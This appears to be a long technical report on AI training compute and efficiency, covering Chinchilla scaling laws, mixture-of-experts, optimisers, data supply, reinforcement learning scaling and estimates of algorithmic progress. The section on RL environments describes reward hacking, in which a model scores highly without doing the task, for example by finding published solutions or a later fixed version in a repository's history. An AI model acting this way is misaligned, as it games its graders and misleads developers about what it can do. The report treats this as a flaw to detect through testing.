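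Even the corrected constants are approximate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the formula to 217 of the smaller runs and gets an E of about 1.9 and a β of 0.44 to 0.46. The constants depend less on how parameters are counted, and they hardly changed when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting.

### One budget, two models

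At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP is enough for either of these runs. The losses are calculated with the corrected constants.

| | Smaller model, more text | Larger model, less text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 350 billion |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0503 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.1248 |
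| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.9923 |

A difference of 0.018 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A balanced model could match the larger model's loss of 1.9923 with 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, which takes 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 53% of the budget.

Both columns resemble real models. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

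Gopher was so large because developers were following an earlier scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. After a hundredfold increase in compute, a model sized by Kaplan's rule would therefore be about three times as large as it should be under Hoffmann's.

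Part of the error came from the schedule Kaplan's team used for adjusting its models' parameters. The adjustments normally get smaller as a training run nears its end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through looked worse than one whose schedule ended at that point. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives two other causes: the team studied small models and left the parameters that turn tokens into numbers out of its parameter counts.

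In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scales. The saving is small in the range that Kaplan tested and grows with compute. The calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, but outsiders don't know which rule developers used for many models.

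### Why developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this ratio doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on much more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, because small models are cheaper to run.

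By the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would match the 70-billion-parameter one if it trained on 3.65 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but each token the model later processes or generates would take half as much. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, including those generated during reinforcement learning.

The Chinchilla law is least accurate for such lopsided models. It adds the two losses separately, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed two sets of training runs and found that the benefits interact: increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

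L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

On three runs much larger than those used for fitting, the average prediction error was 5.2% with the Chinchilla law and 0.7% with the new one. An error of 5% is large here, since the two models in the table above differ by less than 1%. On the other dataset, the error fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also differs between the two laws by a factor of 100 at frontier scale, so the rule of 20 is a poor basis for guessing how a developer trained a 2026 model.

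### Mixture of experts

The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, like Beam. They use only some of their parameters at a time, so they can store much more knowledge without doing more arithmetic per token.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure how much compute a mixture-of-experts design saves. In their main test, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used over 7 times as much compute. The advantage grew with the compute budget and with the share of experts that were inactive.

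Other estimates are much lower. Gundlach and colleagues take a factor of 2 from earlier literature, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, gives a guess of 2 to 3. Some early work found that the advantage disappears in large models, but Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that this work may have understated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens.

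The saving in chip time is also smaller than the saving in FLOP, because spreading experts over many chips lowers utilisation. If utilisation fell from 35.7% to 22.0%, as in the multilingual models described earlier, a 7-fold saving in FLOP would become a 4.3-fold saving in chip time.

### Cheaper attention

Ordinary attention takes much more computation on long texts, because doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reduces that number with two kinds of layer. Some merge every 4 tokens into one entry and attend only to the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in the larger model. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries.

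With a million tokens of context, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored context. This is despite having more active parameters, 49 billion compared with 37 billion. But DeepSeek counts an operation in a shorter number format as a fraction of an operation, so part of the reduction in FLOP comes from lower precision.

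*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which most input tokens skip much of the computation in the upper half of the network, so it uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. Lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the compute per generated token by only a quarter.

Such changes save little compute in pre-training, because most of it uses short texts. DeepSeek-V4's training began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and switched to the more efficient attention only when the sequences reached 64,000. The benefit comes later, when agents and reasoning models process very long contexts, so a measure of pre-training efficiency would miss nearly all of it.

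Closed models differ in this respect too. Epoch AI timed how long four of them took to begin answering. The delay grew with the square of the context length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The Claude models may therefore use a type of attention that needs less computation, though Anthropic has not published their design.

### Better optimisers

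An optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments to the parameters. For years nearly everyone used AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. A newer optimiser, Muon, adjusts a whole table of parameters at once, evening out the adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate.

*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser reaches any given loss with 48–52% of the compute that AdamW needs. But many such comparisons use a badly tuned AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) doubled AdamW's speed on one common small-model recipe by changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. After they tuned every optimiser carefully, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as fast on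 models with 1.2 billion.

If that decline continued, the gain would vanish in frontier models, but the decline may be partly due to poor tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings changed correctly with model size, and almost no gain when they didn't.

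Muon also takes longer per step. In the small tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW did better than Muon on language models when the two were compared by training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues put the overhead below 10% with a good implementation. Several developers have judged Muon worth the extra time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it. The best-supported range for the gain is 1.1 to 1.4, but only for models hundreds of times smaller than these.

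Savings from separate improvements do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues removed changes from a small modern model one at a time to measure the effect of each. Relative to an older network design, the individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving from all the changes together was a factor of 7.9. An estimate that multiplies the best result from each paper will therefore be too high.

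### Better data

Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Testing this requires keeping the model and compute fixed and changing only the text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from public training methods and datasets. They took one training recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

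Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44, but changing both together produced a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain.

In another controlled comparison, the 2024 project DataComp-LM trained models on different public datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the project claimed a 10-fold efficiency gain for its own filtered dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Reflection AI's new filter, by contrast, gave only a 1.35-fold gain.

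These results differ so much mainly because they start from different baselines. Patel and Han's oldest collection, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Reflection AI was improving on a filter that was already good. A developer that already filters its data well should expect a gain closer to 1.35 than to 12 from its next filter.

The results also depend on the scale of the experiments. At 10¹⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model trains on about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion are enough. A frontier model would have to train on the same pages thousands of times. Newer collections would help such a model by being larger as well as cleaner.

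Patel and Han point out that strict filtering may matter less for a large model, which has room for mediocre text as well as good text. They also think better training recipes did more than save compute, because many of the changes kept training stable as models grew. A test on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

The best proportions of web text, code, books and scientific papers depend on what the model is for. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did worse than OpenWebText in Patel and Han's test. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and much of the Pile's specialised text probably didn't help with them. The Pile could have beaten OpenWebText on a test of programming or law.

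*Synthetic text and distillation.* Among methods that use other models' output, distillation saves the most training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This saving is available only to a developer that already has BERT.

A model that trains on too much of other models' output can lose the variety of human writing, so DeepSeek removes mass-produced, automatically generated text from its web data. Synthetic text written for a purpose, such as worked solutions whose answers a program has checked, is less risky because errors can be removed before training.

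### The scale of pre-training in 2026

Open models give the only exact figures. The table uses 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Beam | 23.4 / 501 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,020 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 / 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
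| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 1,600 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 / 552 billion | 45 trillion | 2,810 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

These ratios are not directly comparable with the Chinchilla figure of 20, which is for dense models. Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than dense ones. But the gap is far too wide for that to be the main reason. Developers' desire to make inference cheaper explains more of it.

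The last two rows show how much several improvements can achieve together. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash was about as good after pre-training as V4-Pro, released about three months earlier, and used 45% as much compute. DeepSeek credits both the design and better data but does not separate their effects. V4.1-Flash also trained on images, so the two models' token counts are not fully comparable.

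Patel and Han put frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter, similar to the ratios of the smaller open models in the table.

### The supply of human text

Training datasets are growing faster than the stock of human-written text. The best-known estimate of that stock is in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. It puts public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expects developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a forum post about Beren's argument, expects this to happen in 2028–2031.

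A simple calculation gives similar dates. If training compute grows 5 times a year and developers divide the growth equally between model size and data, the number of training tokens grows by √5, or about 2.2 times a year. Starting at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion in mid-2026, the number would reach 300 trillion in early 2029. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until late 2027, and one of 1,000 trillion until late 2030. A tenfold difference in the stock therefore changes the date by only about three years.

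The stock of text could run out sooner for two reasons. First, much of it is of poor quality. Reflection AI's filters removed over 80% of its web text, not counting duplicates. Second, training small models on very large amounts of text uses up the supply faster. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, but about 240 trillion at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 670.

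Developers can respond by using the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, while further passes helped less and less. At the growth rate above, using all text four times would postpone the limit by 1.7 years. Beam's training already averaged 1.7 passes over its text, so developers have already used part of this gain.

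Repetition also reduces the benefit of strict filtering. A developer that keeps only the best tenth of its text may have to train on it dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than training once on a larger, less selective collection.

Synthetic text has no such fixed limit, since a developer with more compute can generate more of it. Its widespread use suggests that it helps but is not evidence that it can replace new human text at the frontier. Patel and Han did not test whether it can, and they call this a crucial open question because, if synthetic text adds little, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes more optimistically that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

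Images, video and private documents also add to the supply, though they may not teach the same things as public text. The limit also matters less to overall progress than it did a few years ago. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers more than new text.

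## Gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model learn from its own attempts at a task instead of from human text. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed that RL could greatly improve a model's mathematics and programming, and that the trained model did better still when it reasoned for longer. The gain therefore comes partly from training, which the developer pays for once, and partly from extra computation, which adds to the cost of every answer.

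### How a model learns from checkable tasks

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, which the researchers used at Meta to train models on mathematics problems with known answers. At each step the program picks 48 problems, and the model makes 16 attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its calculated probabilities. A checker then scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one.

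Next, the program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the model's other attempts at the same problem. In GRPO, the method that many later ones modify, the measure of this is the advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, but limits how much one step can change the model. The updated model then attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats. Meta's longest runs lasted more than 7,000 steps.

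All the tokens in an attempt share one score, so useless detours in a correct solution also become more likely. But helpful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so they become more likely overall.

If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

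### RL environments

Reinforcement learning (RL) in mathematics often needs only problems and their answers. Most other tasks need an RL environment, which consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, programs or simulated websites those actions affect. Each task also has an instruction and a grader that scores the result. In one task, the environment may be a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. In another, the environment may be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one.

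For an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build reinforcement learning environments. Most of those who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive.

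Buying cheap tasks can waste more money than it saves. Mechanize, a startup that makes RL tasks, estimates that RL uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so a badly made $200 task can waste twelve times its price in compute. Reflection AI trained Beam on nearly a million tasks, which would have cost $200 million to $2 billion at the usual prices. The company presumably produced or collected most of them for far less.

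Tasks must also be of the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% pass rate has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a 73% chance in 64. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found, in about 120,000 H200-hours of experiments, that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. In one series, going beyond 512 attempts brought no further improvement. Tasks can also become too easy, and Khatri and colleagues stop using a problem once the model solves it 90% of the time.

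The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. The model might search for a published solution, or look through a repository's history for a later version where the bug is already fixed. Training then makes the trick more likely, just as it would a real solution. Environment builders need many rounds of testing to find such loopholes. A rising training score is therefore weak evidence of rising ability unless the model also improves on separate tasks with different graders, or people read a sample of its attempts.

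Even a reliable grader can miss important differences between programs, because some that pass the same tests are much better designed than others.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the next twelve months. That is still small compared with the cost of compute. OpenAI, then a larger company, was expected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to maintain quality as the number of tasks grew, because someone has to supervise the experts who write the tasks and check their work.

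### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out whether RL has scaling laws as pre-training does. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters, tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C chip-hours of RL. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half gave B = 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half of the run followed it closely. With that value of B, the formula gives these shares of the total gain:

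| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

Nearly all of the gain falls within a hundredfold range of compute, so forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted an eventual success rate of 100% when fitted to the same first half of the data, but the run was levelling off near 65%.

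A better method can raise the ceiling, the score a model approaches as RL training continues. In a basic recipe, doing the last layer's arithmetic with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, though early progress was slower. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Many other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. A method that does better in a short trial can therefore do worse in a long run.

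The test problems in that study closely resembled the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves also predict performance on other kinds of task. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to results from the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost identical up to step 200. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

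It is therefore hard to tell from a short stretch of data whether a ceiling is near. Meta reports straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, for example, but the middle of an S-curve would look much the same. There may also be no general scaling law for reinforcement learning (RL). *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that no single straight-line law held throughout training in the game Craftax, and argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments.

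How much a model gains from RL also depends on its pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where experiments take little compute. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of RL, and models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

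A language model trained on mathematics text showed the same two effects of pre-training. It is hard to divide the credit between pre-training and RL because some of the improvement that appears during RL is possible only because of better pre-training. The percentages from the chess experiment don't show what the right division would be for frontier models.

### How little information each attempt gives

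Pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example had a loss of 1.97, which means a token carries about 2.8 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit per attempt, and only if the model had an even chance of success. At a pass rate of 2%, it gives an average of 0.14 bits. If attempts are 10,000 tokens long, pre-training provides at least 28,000 times as much information per token.

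The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 compared with pre-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) identifies another inefficiency. The model has to generate every attempt, which is slower than reading existing text because memory bandwidth limits generation speed.

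Yet reasoning models improved a great deal with very little RL compute, so the number of bits must be a poor measure of what a model gains. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns wording, names and other details that help little with solving problems, while the result of an attempt in RL is directly about the skill the developer wants. RL also starts with a model that already has much of the knowledge it needs.

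A constant disadvantage doesn't make returns diminish faster either. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic plot would lie further to the right but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the information per token kept falling during training. That can happen, because attempts get longer as models learn to reason at length and take on longer tasks.

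### Reasoning for longer and trying more than once

OpenAI published a chart of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, at different levels of inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates from the chart that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at almost the same rate on another version of AIME. On some other benchmarks, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

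Extra compute can also pay for several separate attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An average success rate can hide large differences between problems. On a set of puzzles called BoxNet, the 14-billion-parameter model that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts before RL, yet 1,024 attempts per puzzle solved only 34% of the puzzles. If each attempt had a 3.8% chance of success on every puzzle, 1,024 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all, so the chance for most puzzles must have been far below the average. Repeated attempts are also of little use without a way to recognise a correct one. Tests provide this for software, but there is no such test for a business plan.

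Comparing a model's results on one attempt with its results over many helps show what RL does. On mathematics problems, Cheng, Huang and colleagues usually found that RL raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but less likely to solve some that it had solved only rarely. On BoxNet, however, RL on mathematics raised both figures, the first to 9.9% and the second to 51%.

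The evidence from the solutions themselves is also mixed. Across 240 questions, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might still have produced some of these approaches with more attempts, since 16 can easily miss a rare one.

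Agents can also work in parallel. If they attempt the same task independently, the formula above gives the chance that at least one succeeds. If they divide the task, they mainly save time, and the benefit depends on how well the parts can be separated. Ord describes two large and very capable swarms of agents from OpenAI and asks how a swarm's power grows with the number of agents. There seems to be no public curve of this growth comparable to the one for o1's reasoning.

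### Whether more RL is worth its cost

OpenAI's o1 charts also show AIME scores rising with RL compute, but only half as steeply as with inference compute. By Ord's reading, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. A later chart for o3 shows a roughly similar slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

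RL was still a bargain because it started so small. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of the figure for pre-training. That is a share of chip-hours, and the share of FLOP was probably lower, given how little of a chip's arithmetic capacity RL tends to use. Ord illustrates how the economics change as RL grows:

| RL compute, relative to pre-training | After a tenfold increase in RL | Increase in total training compute |
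|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the second row's starting point in July 2025. Beyond that point, increasing RL tenfold raises the total cost nearly tenfold, and Ord concludes that cheap gains from RL are almost over.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for such slow returns is thin. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and RL methods have improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the fitted curve for their own recipe rose more than twice as steeply as the one for GRPO. It goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only about 5 times the compute, though at a much smaller scale and over a narrower range of scores than OpenAI's. Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's first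 reasoning models than about RL in general.

The high cost of long reasoning may also be temporary. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, though some of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware rather than better models.

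### Separating a better model from a larger budget

Comparing an old and a new model at the same inference budget shows how much of the improvement comes from the better model and how much from using more compute per answer. Suppose the old model scores 50% with 10,000 tokens per problem, and the new one scores 80% with 30,000. If the old model gains 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, tripling its budget would bring it to about 64%. The larger budget then accounts for 14 points of the improvement and the better model for 16. If the two models gain different amounts from the same increase in tokens, the split depends on the budget chosen for the comparison. When the models differ in price or compute per token, the budget should be measured in dollars or FLOP.

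In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg expressed the combined gain from RL and longer reasoning as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. They fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. From the curve, they estimated how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, and divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably based on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this ratio was about 9. Across two mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

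Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets researchers roughly separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer thinking, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg assume that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, and attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the half credited to training came from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes the larger share to longer reasoning.

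The factor of 10 is also specific to certain tasks. Reasoning models did better on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Gains were small on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg also ignored other improvements in method, which could bias the estimate. A developer might not have been able to get the same gains by training GPT-4o with ten times as much compute, since there might not be enough good text.

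### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. This is a problem for any rule that uses training compute alone to identify the most capable models.

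Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the saving with hypothetical round numbers. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods cut the pre-training needed for the same performance by a factor of 10, a developer could match GPT-4.5 by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, or $22 million in total instead of $202 million.

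OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the necessary experiments and training tasks would have taken too long, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, developing it probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

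A developer can make this kind of saving only while post-training is small. Epoch AI mentions one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, further growth in RL would substantially raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

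No published figure shows whether GPT-6 returned to larger pre-training runs, and Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too sparse to establish a growth trend. Open models provide partial evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, so DeepSeek returned to larger pre-training runs, though its compute grew more slowly than the frontier trend of 5 times a year. Beam's pre-training was no larger than DeepSeek-V3's, however, and Reflection AI spent more chip time on RL.

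## Estimating the rate of software progress

The training compute that GPT-5 saved through better methods and data is one example of software progress. Published estimates of the general rate range from about 1.6 to 60, meaning that the compute needed falls by that factor each year. Over three years, a rate of 1.6 cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, and a rate of 60 cuts it by a factor of 216,000. Most estimates come from records of past models, and researchers have two main ways of calculating a rate from them.

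### The cheapest model at each level

The simpler method needs only each model's release date, training compute and score on some test. The researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a chart of compute against date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, these models form a falling line whose slope gives the rate. With only two models, the formula is

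yearly rate = (earlier model's compute / later model's compute)^(1 / years between them)

Few pairs of models have equal scores and known compute, so it is sometimes easier to compare the scores of models trained with similar compute. Epoch AI does this with GPT-3, from May 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. To convert the better score into compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over the 5.2 years between the two models, those rates compound to factors of about 37 and 4,300, so an older kind of GPT model would have needed roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b.

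The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applied the full method to about 80 models from March 2023 to September 2025. Its paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), uses scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and calculates a separate rate for each of twelve score levels. The median rate is 16× per year. The average weighted toward levels with more data is 57× per year, rounded to 60× in the title.

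The individual rates vary enormously. The rate is 2 at 50 points on the index, based on two models five weeks apart, and 30,000 at 45 points, based on six models spread over seven months.

As a check, MIRI compared two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests and took about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a rate of at least 10^(12/7.5), or about 40 times a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, producing so many more tokens that it costs more to use. Part of the saving in training compute therefore required more inference compute.

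Converting progress between two models into a yearly rate magnifies errors when the gap between them is short. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro about three months later with 45% of the pre-training compute. That implies a (1/0.45)⁴, or about 24-fold, reduction in compute per year. If the gap had been four months, the reduction would have been about 11-fold.

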